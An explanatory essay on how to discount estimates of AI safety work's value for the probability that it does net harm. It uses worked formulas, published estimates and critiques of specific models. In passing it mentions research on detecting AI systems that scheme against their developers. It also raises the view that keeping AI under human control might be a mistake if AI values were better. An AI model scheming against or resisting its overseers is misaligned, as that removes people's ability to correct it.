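# How to allow for the chance of net harm when estimating the value of AI safety work

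## What a sign error is and how estimates leave it out

AI safety work is research, policy work and advocacy meant to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence might do. People who fund it or are considering a career in it sometimes try to estimate how much good it will do. They usually calculate its expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A project with a 20% chance of producing a benefit of 100 units and an 80% chance of producing nothing has an expected value of 20 units.

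That sum leaves out the possibility that the project makes things worse. Suppose the 20% chance of an effect consists of a 16% chance of gaining 100 units and a 4% chance of losing 100. The expected value is then 16 minus 4, or 12 units. These numbers are illustrative, but real estimates of AI safety work often omit the chance of harm.

Most of those estimates concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Estimators can't observe how many extinctions a project has prevented, so they multiply four factors. The first is the size of the risk, say a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. The second is the share of that risk which the work removes. The third is the counterfactual contribution, meaning the part of the result that would not have happened without this particular person or grant. The fourth is the value at stake, usually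 a number of lives.

Few people publish such figures. Michaël Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether AI safety had any counterpart to GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar. Michael Dickens, who builds cost-effectiveness models, answered that it did not. Although he thought people should make more of these estimates, he said that anyone making one would have to invent some of the inputs, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would radically change the result. These problems make the size of the estimated benefit uncertain, but each factor in the chain is normally zero or more, so their product cannot be negative however wrong the inputs are.

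### Sign errors and the symbols for them

A sign error is judging a project beneficial when its net effect is harmful, or the reverse. The first kind is the main concern here, since people rarely fund projects they believe are harmful. The base rate of sign error is how often comparable projects that were judged beneficial when chosen turned out to be harmful on net.

Let p be the probability that the project affects the outcome that matters, and q the probability that its effect is harmful, given that it has one. The base rate gives a starting value for q if the count leaves out projects that did nothing. B is the size of the benefit if the project helps, set at 100 units in the running example. The harm ratio, r, is the average size of the harm if the project backfires, divided by B. At r = 1, a backfire does as much harm as a success does good, and at r = 3 it does three times as much.

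The naive estimate is p × B, which assumes that every effect is good. In the opening example p is 0.2, so the naive estimate is 20. Setting q at 0.2 and r at 1 gives the corrected figure of 12.

### No effect, possible harm and expected harm

The mildest doubt about a safety project is that it will do nothing. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 essay, argues something like this about work that AI companies already have a commercial reason to do. In its simplified model, a company funds safety until another dollar spent there earns no more than a dollar spent on making its systems more capable. An outsider who does commercially useful safety work is then mostly replacing work the company would have paid for anyway. In the symbols above, this is a claim that p is small. A small p shrinks a project's value towards zero, and the money may do more good elsewhere, but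 a small p cannot by itself turn a benefit into a harm. The essay does add a small harm, because the company can spend what it saves on advancing its systems faster.

A stronger doubt is that the project may turn out harmful. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic, gave several ways this could happen in an October 2025 interview excerpted in the compilation *Quotes*. Even research on detecting AI systems that scheme against their developers, which sounds about as safe as any in the field, might lead people to use a method that fails instead of one that would have worked. It might also persuade them that the problem is closer to solved than it is. These are reasons to think that q is above zero, perhaps well above it, but they don't yet show that the research is a bad idea.

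Work has negative expected value only if its expected harm outweighs its expected benefit. *Quotes* includes an argument about this from the computer engineer Wei Dai. He calls some safety problems "legible", meaning that company leaders and policymakers can understand them and would probably hold back an AI system until they were solved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the obscure problems that leaders would overlook. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, at least for existential risk. Whether he is right depends on how much time the obscure problems need and how much of that time the work takes away. The claim is about the average over all outcomes, so a story about how one project could go wrong doesn't establish it.

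A project that could do harm may still have positive expected value, depending on how large the harm would be. Suppose that in the running example p = 0.5 and q = 0.3 (again invented inputs), so the project has a 35% chance of helping, a 15% chance of doing harm and a 50% chance of doing nothing. If harms are as large as benefits, its expected value is 35 minus 15, or 20 units. If harms are three times as large, it is 35 minus 45, or minus 10. In both cases the naive estimate is 50 and the project is more than twice as likely to help as to harm. Knowing that a project could backfire, or that it will probably help, is therefore not enough to decide whether to accept it.

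### Judging before and after the event

Funding a project that did harm was not necessarily a mistake. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) distinguishes two senses in which one act can be better than another. An act is objectively better if its consequences are better, and subjectively better if its expected value is higher given the decision-maker's probabilities at the time. If a funder backs the project worth 20 units in the last example and it does harm, the funder has made the subjectively better choice but the objectively worse one.

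Whether a decision was a sign error depends on its net effect, which is judged in hindsight. A base rate of 30% would therefore not mean that 30% of the decisions were foolish, because it could include sensible decisions that turned out badly and would leave out reckless projects that turned out well by luck.

A funder can catch a different mistake in advance. Someone who estimates a project's value at 50, when the evidence already available implies an expected value of minus 10, has made a poor decision even if the project succeeds. Leaving out the term for harm makes this mistake more likely.

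Some philosophers doubt that anyone can add up all the consequences of an act. Cluelessness is having no adequate grounds for saying whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternative. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out the philosopher James Lenman's 2000 argument that many acts, including trivial ones, affect which people are later born, and so have enormous effects that nobody can foresee. Greaves replies that such effects cancel out in expectation, because there is no more reason to expect them from acting than from not acting. In the harder cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are real reasons to expect both good and bad indirect effects, and no clear way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes this distinction. *Quotes* tentatively suggests that AI safety is one of the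 harder cases, and that calling a project positive or negative in expectation takes an arbitrary judgement. One response is to hold a range of values for q instead of a single number.

### A calculator with no term for harm

In April 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, weighing a career in AI safety against one in business, put numbers on the choice. Hazem Hassan (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, published a spreadsheet that estimates the worth of one additional early-career safety researcher. The answer comes out in GiveWell-equivalent dollars, meaning the donations to GiveWell's top charities that would do the same amount of good. The calculation follows the usual chain, with these default inputs:

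| Factor | Default input | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe | Attributed, wrongly, to the forecasting group Samotsvety |
| Share of the risk removed | 5% of it for each doubling of cumulative research | A range suggested in an online comment |
| One researcher's output | 1.7 out of about 15,000 researcher-years, adjusted for quality | 3.6 working years, marked down for inexperience |
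| Counterfactual contribution | 30% | Hassan's own judgement |
| People at stake | About 90 billion | Future births, reduced for other extinction risks and for the chance of recovery |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 | GiveWell's range of $3,000 to $5,500 |

The career is short because the model ends it around 2033, the assumed arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do). To match the published total of $13.6 million by giving to GiveWell's charities, the student would have to donate an average of $5.1 million a year. Multiplying the inputs in the table gives only about $4.6 million, or about $6.6 million if the researcher's output is first converted into a fraction of a doubling. Both are less than half the published total, so the spreadsheet seems to use at least one value that the table does not show. In a later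 comment, Hassan mentions 7% per doubling, which would close part of the gap.

A larger problem emerged in May, when a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%, and that a January 2026 forecast cited for the arrival date did not exist. Hassan could not say where the 0.75% had come from, and thought it had probably been included unchecked while an AI model was finding sources. On 18 May a warning appeared at the top of the post, saying that other numbers were probably wrong too, that readers should enter their own, and that the post was endorsed only as a demonstration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies.

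The total rises in proportion to the risk, so correcting the risk from 0.75% to 25% multiplies the total by about 33, to roughly $450 million. If the researcher's work raises the risk instead of lowering it, the correction magnifies the harm by just as much, and having more people at stake also makes it worse. Hassan also listed what a reader would have to believe to reject a career in AI safety, such as that the risk is tiny, that research barely reduces it, and that the researcher is easy to replace. Every item concerns the size of the benefit or the appeal of the alternative, and the list leaves out the possibility that the work might do harm.

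*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, posted on LessWrong at about the same time as the student's spreadsheet, makes the same omission. It estimates one life saved per year of work on pessimistic assumptions and one per five minutes of work on median ones, so even the pessimistic case is positive. When a commenter asked about research that also makes AI systems easier to deploy, the author agreed that some people's work was probably net negative, but added that "everyone seems to disagree on whose work exactly".

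Within hours of publication, Dickens replied to Hassan, praising much of the model's setup but saying the biggest thing missing was the possibility that safety research is net harmful. Dickens believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialise, which sped up its development. With less confidence, Dickens added that practical work on today's models may crowd out research that matters more in the long run.

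Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, went further two days later. Yudkowsky wrote of work that touches AI: "It's having the sign end up positive that is the hard part." On this view, even a neutral result is hard to achieve, because worthless research still takes up attention and researchers who exaggerate their progress give people false hope. In the symbols used here, this means p is close to 1 and q is high. Another commenter, Mo Putera, pointed to a model by the research group Rethink Priorities whose default settings give a small AI project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 70% chance of helping if it has one. That puts p at 3.6% and q at 30%. The two positions differ widely on p, which affects the size of a project's expected value, but the sign depends only on q and r.

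Hassan, who had not thought about the problem before, suggested assuming a 90% chance that AI safety work reduces the risk by 10% for each doubling of staff, and a 10% chance that it increases the risk by the same amount. This sets q at 0.1 and r at 1, and lowers the expected reduction from 10% per doubling to 8%. Hassan asked whether this was too rudimentary. The structure is sound because it finally allows the estimate to be negative. But the inputs are placeholders, with no evidence for either the 10% chance of harm or the assumption that harms and benefits are equally large. The method also treats the field as a whole, when a particular researcher could do harm even if the field helps overall, or the reverse.

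Dickens was unsure about the formula and thought it mattered less than the principle that nobody should start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why safety work has done harm in the past and how they will avoid repeating it. Such an explanation would help identify dangerous projects, but the person filling in the spreadsheet would still need a number for q.

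## Choosing a starting probability of harm

Nobody has counted how often AI safety projects turn out harmful, so a starting value for q has to come from what people in the field believe. A few funders and researchers have estimated the chance that such work makes things worse, with figures from about 10% to almost 50%. The estimates vary partly because the people making them disagree and partly because they are answering different questions. They differ on whether a project that achieves nothing counts as a failure, whether the period is the next few decades or the whole future, and whether the work is a single grant or everything the field does.

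### Converting a statement into q

Since q is the probability of harm given that a project has some effect, the first thing to settle is what a speaker has done with projects that have none. Let g be the overall chance that a project helps and h the overall chance that it does harm. Then p = g + h, and

q = h / (g + h).

Rob Wiblin gave two versions of the same odds in 80,000 Hours' October 2025 podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (excerpted in *Quotes*). He first asked Karnofsky whether people could be reasonably confident that a well-defined safety project was beneficial, say 60% likely to be positive against 40% "neutral or harmful", or whether the odds were more like 51/49. The 40% covers both harm and no effect, so q could be anything from 0 to 0.4. If half of that 40% is harm, then g is 0.6, h is 0.2 and q is 0.25.

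Later in the conversation, Wiblin said he thought it overwhelmingly likely that any given piece of today's work would not matter in the end. But if people look back in 20 to 50 years at work that did have an effect, in areas such as alignment research and security, he would put the odds that it helped at about 60/40. This implies a small p and a q of 0.4. The overall chance of harm is p × q, which is only 4% if p is 0.1, so using his 40% as the overall chance would badly overstate it.

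Someone who is almost certain that their work is "net positive" may mean that its expected value is positive. If so, their statement doesn't provide a value for q.

### How the horizon changes q

Karnofsky told Wiblin that 60/40 becomes more reasonable as the scope of the intended effect gets smaller. But he thought most people who go into AI safety hope to improve the future over billions of years, and on that scale he called the odds "worse than 51/49", meaning closer to even. He expected them to move towards "50+ε%", just above half, as people discovered more considerations they had missed. That puts q just under 0.5. Karnofsky did not say whether he was leaving out projects with no effect, but this hardly matters over billions of years, because almost anything a person does will have changed something.

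His figure and Wiblin's can both be right. Suppose a project's effect over the next few decades has probability q of being harmful, and let f be the probability that later events reverse its sign. The long-run probability of harm is then

q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f = q + f(1 − 2q).

If q is 0.4 and f is 0.45 (an invented input), the long-run probability of harm is 0.49. If f is 0.5, the near-term result carries no information about the long run, so the long-run probability of harm is 0.5 whatever the value of q.

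Besides worrying about later reversals, Karnofsky doubted that people know what a good outcome would be. Methods for keeping AI systems under human control might be a mistake if those systems would have had better values than the humans controlling them. He also pointed out that nearly everything in AI affects policy, usually by pushing it towards either more centralised or more widely spread control of the technology. Having a few tightly regulated projects makes sense if the greater danger is AI systems seizing power, but having many makes sense if it is humans seizing power. Because either danger could prove greater, he thought a push in either direction had a chance of harm approaching 50%.

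Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that giving out bed nets to prevent malaria would also come very close to a 50/50 chance of net harm if one judged it by its effects on all future generations. Global health has the advantage that almost everyone in it wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, while in AI some group is usually working for the opposite of what a project is trying to achieve. Even so, a funder comparing the two causes should use the same time horizon for both. Setting q at 0.49 for safety research and at zero for bed nets would mean judging safety research over billions of years and bed nets over a few. Karnofsky still thought AI was probably the most important cause to work on, though not by orders of magnitude, because uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms offsets part of the size of its effects.

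Summaries can easily omit these qualifications. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a June 2026 post that Luc Brinkman co-wrote, opens by saying that Karnofsky thinks there is a 49% chance his actions are making things worse. A footnote says that this is a paraphrase and quotes him at length, but the opening line alone presents a rough remark about the very long run as a precise probability of harm with no time horizon.

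A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for projects meant to improve the distant future, gave a less extreme figure. Speaking only personally, the grantmaker doubted that anyone could find an action with more than a 60% or perhaps 70% chance of being net positive for the long-term future. The reasons were mostly theoretical. For example, a plan to persuade a particular senator to back a bill limiting the size of AI models works only if a series of assumptions holds, and there is little evidence for checking them. The same is true of a study of one fault in one kind of model, done in the hope of advancing safety more than capabilities.

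The grantmaker thought the odds were even worse for people who do not expect a serious risk of extinction in the near or medium term. In the formula above, the difference is in f. Extinction is permanent, so a project that prevents it settles much of the long-run outcome, and later events have less chance to reverse the project's effect. If no such turning point is close, an early gain has to survive centuries of other influences.

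The grantmaker's 60–70% is a ceiling on the probability of net benefit, which leaves at least 30–40% for harm or no effect. If nearly every action has some effect in the long run, q is at least 0.3 to 0.4 even for the best projects available. If some of that 30–40% is the chance that the work changes nothing, q could be lower. The grantmaker also asked readers not to rely on the exact numbers. In the grantmaker's view, ten more years of thought without new evidence could not push the probability of benefit much above 90%, and it was surely more than a tiny fraction above 50%, but anything in between seemed defensible. On that account, q could be anywhere from 0.1 to almost 0.5.

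Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, came to a gloomier view. Whenever he investigated an AI-related project as a way to improve the long-term future, he concluded that it was nearly as likely to do harm as good, and he ended up mostly supporting indirect work such as research and training. This again puts q just under 0.5, though the estimate may apply better to policy, his main area, than to technical research.

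### A more optimistic view of safety research

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, called AI safety research "unlikely to backfire" and listed it among the "robustly positive" actions, meaning those very likely to be beneficial across a wide range of scenarios. He gave no probability. If "unlikely" means between 5% and 20%, which is only one way to read it, q is probably near that range.

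McAleese and Karnofsky differ partly because they were addressing different questions. McAleese was writing about the effect of safety research in general on existential risk, and Karnofsky about the effect of one person's projects on everything that follows. But McAleese also offered little support for his claim. He contrasted safety research with speeding up AI development, which he thought could easily do harm, but did not examine how the research itself might do harm. He had just warned that missing one important consideration could make a seemingly beneficial action harmful.

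McAleese estimated that delaying superintelligent AI by a year would give researchers time to cut the risk from it by about one percentage point. Asteroids, nuclear war and other continuing dangers would add only about 0.003 points over the same year, so on those figures delay is clearly good. But he put the combined risk from other new technologies, such as engineered pandemics, at about 8% this century, close to the 10% he used for AI, and a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent those disasters. If they are likely to come soon, delay could raise the total risk. People who worry that safety research speeds up AI usually count the speed-up as a harm, but on this analysis, whether it is harmful depends on quantities that nobody knows well.

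### One project and the whole field

Wiblin found it hard to believe that safety work as a whole was barely more likely to help than to harm. He imagined doubling the number of people in every area at once, from interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) to governance. He thought this should produce more and better work, and giving it only a 51% chance of improving matters seemed harsh to him.

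Karnofsky agreed that doing far more of everything would probably have better than 51/49 odds of helping. He saw no conflict with his own figure, which was for a person choosing a project, who has to accept a large chance of doing harm. A larger sample has less noise, so if each person is slightly more likely to help than to harm, and their results are not perfectly correlated, the group's odds improve as more people join. He added that someone trying to double the field could also go about it counterproductively.

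A field as a whole can be much less likely to do harm than each project in it. Suppose 1,001 projects each have a 51% chance of helping, every effect is the same size, and the results are independent. The chance that their combined effect is good is then about 74%. If each project's chance is 52%, the combined chance rises to about 90%, the figure Hassan suggested for safety work as a whole. So a person can believe that the field has only a 10% chance of doing harm while each project in it has a 48% chance. Real projects share assumptions and can fail together, so the field's chance of helping is lower than in this example.

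An estimate for one grant or career therefore needs the q for a single project, while an estimate for a programme that expands the whole field needs the q for the field. Using the field's 0.1 for one researcher would greatly understate the probability of harm that the same beliefs imply for that researcher.

### Whether 50% is the right default

A 50% starting probability of harm may seem natural when nobody can tell whether a project will help or harm. The AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah disagreed about a similar idea in an online discussion of interpretability research. Ngo thought only two parts of AI safety looked robustly good: interpretability aimed at how models work internally, and agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason. He felt confused about whether most of the rest, including tests of what models can do and almost all governance work,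 was good, bad or neutral on balance, even in expectation.

Shah answered that any action might turn out net negative, even a donation to a malaria charity, but that safety work in aggregate still reduced risk substantially in expectation. He took Ngo to be treating work that could be net positive or net negative as if its expected effect were zero. He allowed that Ngo might instead mean that people should avoid actions that could backfire, even when their expected value is positive. Ngo's own complaint was that work without a principled basis helps only by luck and can easily do harm too.

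Shah thought there was at least a 10% chance that any reasonable group within AI safety, or the entire community, would make things worse. This is an overall chance of harm, so it has to be divided by p to get q. If the group is certain to have some effect, q is at least 0.1, and if it has only an even chance of having one, q is at least 0.2. Because the 10% is a minimum, it is consistent with both Ngo's doubts and Shah's optimism.

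Shah's argument for optimism starts from the idea that the chance of success in a complicated situation usually follows an S-shaped curve. Extra effort changes little near the bottom or top of the curve, but in the middle many different improvements each raise the chance of success. Someone who thinks the outcome is still open, as Ngo did, should therefore expect ordinary engineering work to help. Among the exceptions Shah mentioned is that people might be almost unable to tell improvements from mistakes. He thought few people really believed this, but q depends on that assumption. Mistakes matter as much as improvements on the steep part of the curve, so the steepness makes the effect larger without making it more likely to be good.

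Another safety researcher used a board game analogy to defend the value of trying. Two equally skilled teams are given the rules of an unfamiliar game. One studies them for an hour, while the other throws them away and watches television. Neither team has had any feedback, and the first team's plans could backfire, but most people would bet on the first team. The analogy is a fair reason to put q below 0.5. It works less well against the doubts Karnofsky raised, because both teams know what counts as winning and were given complete rules.

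Ngo suspected that he and Shah disagreed partly about scale. They agreed that no single line of engineering work makes reliable progress, but Ngo was readier to say the same of a large group of people doing such work. That would be reasonable if the people in the group share a mistaken assumption, because adding more of them would then do little to make progress more reliable.

Setting q at 0.5 is a strong claim because it assumes that the effort spent choosing a project gave no information about whether it would do net good or net harm. If harms are as large as benefits, it makes the expected value exactly zero. Someone who doesn't know q should instead use a range, which might include both positive and negative expected values. The range can extend above 0.5, since Yudkowsky's view that a positive sign is the hard part implies that q is above 0.5 for a typical project. A sensible procedure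 is to start near 0.5 and move away only as far as there are reasons to. Careful selection by people who are trying to help is a reason to go lower, but it doesn't establish how much lower.

### What a measured base rate would need

All these figures are judgments, including those from people who have spent years choosing projects. When asked whether the estimate came from reviewing grants, the Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker said it came mainly from theory. The fund had not tracked its harmful grants well enough to name its ten worst, though it was working on this.

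One obstacle is "hidden failure", a term from Brinkman's post *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*. A project can attract users, citations and funding and still make things worse, without the people running it ever finding out. A company that sells something nobody wants soon runs short of money, but a safety project has no equivalent signal.

To measure a base rate of harm, researchers would need a list of projects drawn up when funders chose them, so that forgotten projects are still counted. They would also need to set a time horizon. People other than the funders and project staff should then judge whether each project had an effect and whether things would have gone better without it. Since no one can observe a change in the probability of extinction, these assessors would have to judge nearer-term outcomes instead, such as whether a company adopted a safety method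 and dropped a better one as a result.

Researchers would also need about 100 independent projects that had an effect to estimate q to within ten percentage points either way with 95% confidence, which is just enough to distinguish 40% from 50%. If only a tenth of projects have an effect, they would have to examine about 1,000. Narrowing the margin to one point, to distinguish 49% from 50%, would take about 9,600 projects with an effect, or 96,000 in all. Researchers could therefore in principle check Wiblin's figure for the coming decades, but not Karnofsky's, even ignoring how long they would have to wait.

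### A starting range

Put in the same terms, the stated views look like this:

| Speaker | What the statement is about | Horizon | Leaves out "no effect"? | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin | One project | 20 to 50 years | Yes | 0.4 |
| Karnofsky | One person's projects | Billions of years | Unclear, but matters little | Just under 0.5 |
| Fund grantmaker | The best single actions | Long-term future | Unclear | At least 0.3 to 0.4, with 0.1 to almost 0.5 defensible |
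| Muehlhauser | One AI-related project | Long-term future | Unclear | Just under 0.5 |
| Shah | A group of researchers, or the field | Not stated | No | At least 0.1 |
| McAleese | Safety research in general | Mostly this century | Unclear | Low, with no number given |

For one project judged over the next few decades, a reasonable starting range for the probability of harm is 0.2 to 0.5, or 0.4 if a calculation needs a single number. Only Wiblin gives a figure for exactly this probability. The lower end allows for McAleese's optimism and for the possibility that some of the grantmaker's 30–40% is work that has no effect. The upper end reflects Karnofsky's warning that people tend to overestimate how reliably good their actions are. Rethink Priorities' default of 30% also falls within the range, though it is a placeholder. For effects over the very long run, 0.4 to slightly above 0.5 fits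 the stated views better.

Several of these people have worked in the same small community and know the same arguments, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. Narrowing the range because of that agreement would be a mistake.

The width of the range matters in practice. In the running example, with p at 0.2 and harms as large as benefits, raising q from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the corrected value from 12 units to 4, and raising it to 0.5 reduces the value to zero.

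## Turning the probability of harm into a discount

Once a funder has chosen a value for q, they can allow for harm by multiplying the project's estimated value by a number that depends only on q and the harm ratio r. This multiplier is the same however likely the project is to have any effect and however many lives are at stake.

### Deriving the discount factor

A project has an effect with probability p. Given an effect, it gains B with probability 1 − q and loses r × B with probability q. Its expected value is therefore

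EV = p[(1 − q)B − qrB] = pB[(1 − q) − qr] = pB[1 − q(1 + r)].

The part outside the last bracket, pB, is the naive estimate. The bracket is the discount factor:

D = 1 − q(1 + r).

The 1 + r is there because, for each unit of probability that moves from benefit to harm, the project loses a benefit, worth 1, and gains a harm, worth r. People often subtract only the chance of harm, multiplying the estimate by 1 − q, which treats a backfire as if it had no effect. With q at 0.4 and harms as large as benefits, this gives a multiplier of 0.6 when the right one is 0.2.

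When r = 1, the formula reduces to D = 1 − 2q. A 10% probability of harm then gives a discount factor of 0.8, 40% gives 0.2, and 49% gives 0.02. In the running example, with p at 0.2, the naive estimate of 20 units falls to 16, 4 and 0.4. The same error in q changes the estimate by a larger proportion the closer q is to a half. Raising q from 10% to 15% cuts the project's estimated value by an eighth, while raising it from 40% to 45% cuts it by half.

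When harms and benefits differ in size, the break-even probability of harm is no longer 50%. Setting D to zero gives 1/(1 + r).

| Probability of harm (q) | r = 0.3 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 45% | 0.42 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Break-even probability | 77% | 50% | 25% |

At a 10% probability of harm, a tenfold change in r makes only a moderate difference. At 45%, the same change separates a project worth almost half its naive value from one with an expected net harm about as large as that value.

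A funder who has a view about q but not r can calculate the value of r at which a project breaks even, which is (1 − q)/q. This is 9 if q is 10%, 2.3 if q is 30% and 1.5 if q is 40%. At 40%, the funder needs only to judge whether a typical backfire would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a success would do good.

Someone who is unsure of q can use the same formula. For a fixed r, D falls in a straight line as q rises, so a person who thinks 0.2 and 0.5 are equally likely can use the average, 0.35. A person who has a range for q but doesn't know how likely the values in it are gets a range for D.

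### Discounting a published estimate

Hassan's estimate of $13.6 million for one safety researcher's career shows how much the discount can change a result. Some of the estimate's inputs were wrong, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic. The last column discounts the equivalent yearly donation of $5.1 million.

| q | r | D | Total value | Equivalent yearly donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
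| 10% | 1 | 0.80 | $10.9 million | $4.1 million |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.61 | $8.3 million | $3.1 million |
| 40% | 1 | 0.20 | $2.7 million | $1.0 million |
| 49% | 1 | 0.02 | $270,000 | $100,000 |
| 30% | 3 | −0.20 | −$2.7 million | None |

Hardly anyone can donate $5.1 million a year, so the original figure seemed to settle Hassan's choice between research and business. A successful founder might donate $1 million, and some well-paid employees could donate $100,000. The discount can therefore reverse a choice between two careers even when both still have positive expected value.

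The right multiplier depends on what the estimate already includes. D applies to an estimate that counts every effect as a benefit. Some estimates count only the successes and treat everything else as zero, which makes them p(1 − q)B. The multiplier for those is 1 − rq/(1 − q), which is a third instead of a fifth when q = 40% and r = 1. Other estimates may already average over good and bad results, and discounting those again would count the harm twice. Hassan's figure for the share of the risk removed came from an online comment, and if the commenter had already allowed for research that does harm, the table above is too pessimistic.

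### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

A few published models do include harm. In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a tool for comparing work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk, which by default gives AI projects a "nontrivial chance" of raising the risk they are meant to lower. The default settings for an AI safety programme costing billions of dollars gave it a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it had one, the effect was good with a probability of 70%, and a bad effect was 30% as large as a good one. In the symbols used here, p is 0.027, q is 0.3 and r is 0.3, so

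D = 1 − 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.61.

The defaults that Mo Putera quoted to Hassan for a small AI project differ only in p, so they give the same discount factor.

The programme has a 1.9% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of doing harm. If B is 100, the naive estimate is 2.7 units and the corrected estimate is about 1.6. One critic of the defaults mistook the 2.7% chance of having an effect for the chance of success, and also left the chance of harm out of a rival calculation. Making both mistakes produces the naive estimate instead of the corrected one.

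The harm setting is also easy to misread. A setting of 30% means that a harmful outcome would raise extinction risk by 30% as much as a success would lower it, not that the total risk would rise by 30%. The tool's small project lowers the risk by at most about 0.0055 percentage points. If the total risk were 5%, a 30% rise would add 1.5 points, which would make r more than 250 and the project very harmful in expectation.

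All these settings are placeholders. One of the model's builders thought it plausible that spending a few billion dollars was more likely to have an effect than under the defaults, but that the effect was less likely to be good. If, for example, p doubled to 0.054 and q rose to 0.55 (invented inputs), the two changes would nearly cancel with r at 0.3, and the programme would be worth 1.5 units instead of 1.6. With r at 1, its value would fall from 1.1 units to minus 0.5. The positive result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that backfires are small.

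Rethink Priorities considered using a simple discount for failure but chose to simulate it instead. In each of the model's 150,000 samples, the project randomly succeeds, does nothing or backfires. With enough samples, the average approaches pB × D. Unlike a discount, the simulation also shows how widely the results vary, which matters to anyone who especially wants to avoid doing harm.

But 150,000 samples were far too few. On the settings above, the project would have any effect in only about 4,000 of them and would backfire in about 1,200, and few of those effects would change whether humanity survives. When the team allowed for a long future, a handful of samples with enormous populations dominated the average, so it switched between positive and negative from one run to the next. It stabilized only after billions of samples. A positive result from a single run of such a model is therefore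 weak evidence that the project is beneficial, even if every input is right.

The model also draws each input independently, and the formula for D makes a similar assumption. Rethink Priorities warned that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity colonises space quickly, their expected value could be "massively negative". For example, suppose that two futures are equally likely. In the smaller one B is 10 and q is 5%, and in the larger one B is 190 and q is 55%. On average B is 100 and q is 30%, so with p at 0.2 and r at 1 the formula gives 8 units. Calculating each future separately gives 1.8 units for the smaller and minus 3.8 for the larger, an average of minus 1. Nobody has shown that AI projects follow this pattern, but anyone who expects the chance of harm to vary with the stakes should calculate the value of each future separately before averaging.

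### What a lower chance of harm is worth

Laura Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities lets us see how much a change in q matters when the other inputs stay the same. Duffy modelled twelve hypothetical $100 million projects to reduce existential risk, counting only the benefits to people living in the next 120 to 180 years. Each project has four inputs: the probability that it has an effect, the probability that the effect is good, the size of a bad effect relative to a good one, and the amount of risk that a success removes, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars.

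Three pairs of these projects differ only in the chance of harm. All six have a 90% chance of having an effect, and for each, a backfire does 0.1 to 0.6 times as much harm as a success does good. The results are in years of healthy life per $1,000, averaged without risk aversion.

| Scenarios | Risk removed by a success (basis points per $1 billion) | Result if q = 45% | Result if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
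| 3 and 4 | 0.5 to 5 | 88 | 188 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 to 10 | 200 | 374 |
| 8 and 7 | 5 to 15 | 422 | 844 |

Cutting the chance of harm from 45% to 10% roughly doubles the value of each project. The formula gives about the same result. With r at 0.35, the middle of Duffy's range, D rises from 0.39 to 0.87, a factor of 2.2. In scenario 3, this cut is worth nearly as much as doubling the amount of risk that a success removes, which would turn it into scenario 5. Project designers might well find it easier to make a backfire less likely than to make a success twice as large.

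The simulated figures are approximate. Scenarios 1 and 2, which have a 20% chance of an effect and a 45% chance of harm, are identical except that a success removes twice as much risk in scenario 2. Scenario 2's result should therefore be double scenario 1's, but the reported figures are 13 for scenario 1 and 47 for scenario 2. Random variation in the simulation probably explains the discrepancy, because projects whose gains and losses nearly cancel need more samples for a stable average.

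Duffy acknowledged that several of the assumptions favour existential risk work, including that a backfire never does more harm than a success does good. With r at 1 or less and q never above 45%, D cannot fall below 0.1, so every project has a positive expected value by construction. (A funder who is even slightly averse to making things worse would reject the ones with a 45% chance of harm.)

Dividing the results for scenarios 3 and 4 by their discount factors gives a naive estimate of about 220 years of healthy life per $1,000 for both. If harms were as large as benefits, scenario 4 would be worth about 176, but scenario 3 would fall to 22, close to the 19 that Duffy calculated for the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. If harms were three times as large as benefits, scenario 4 would be worth about 130 and scenario 3 about minus 180. There is reason to think r could be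 well above Duffy's range, in which case the comparison with bed nets depends mostly on q.

### A model in which gains and losses nearly cancel

Rethink Priorities (2026) has since launched a fund that uses a newer model to help divide donations between causes. The model evaluates whole grantmaking funds, including the risk that their grants backfire. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, it uses a distribution of possible results for each fund, which can include harmful ones, instead of a single set of values for p, q and r.

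A worked example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* still lets us put a limit on D for a fund that supports AI safety. The fund scores 1.1 × 10³⁰ on data from March 2026 for a donor who values people in the far future, when the model averages over all outcomes. The example then repeats the calculation for a donor who distrusts very optimistic scenarios, giving full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, rapidly less above that, and none beyond the 99.9th. The score becomes −2.7 × 10³¹.

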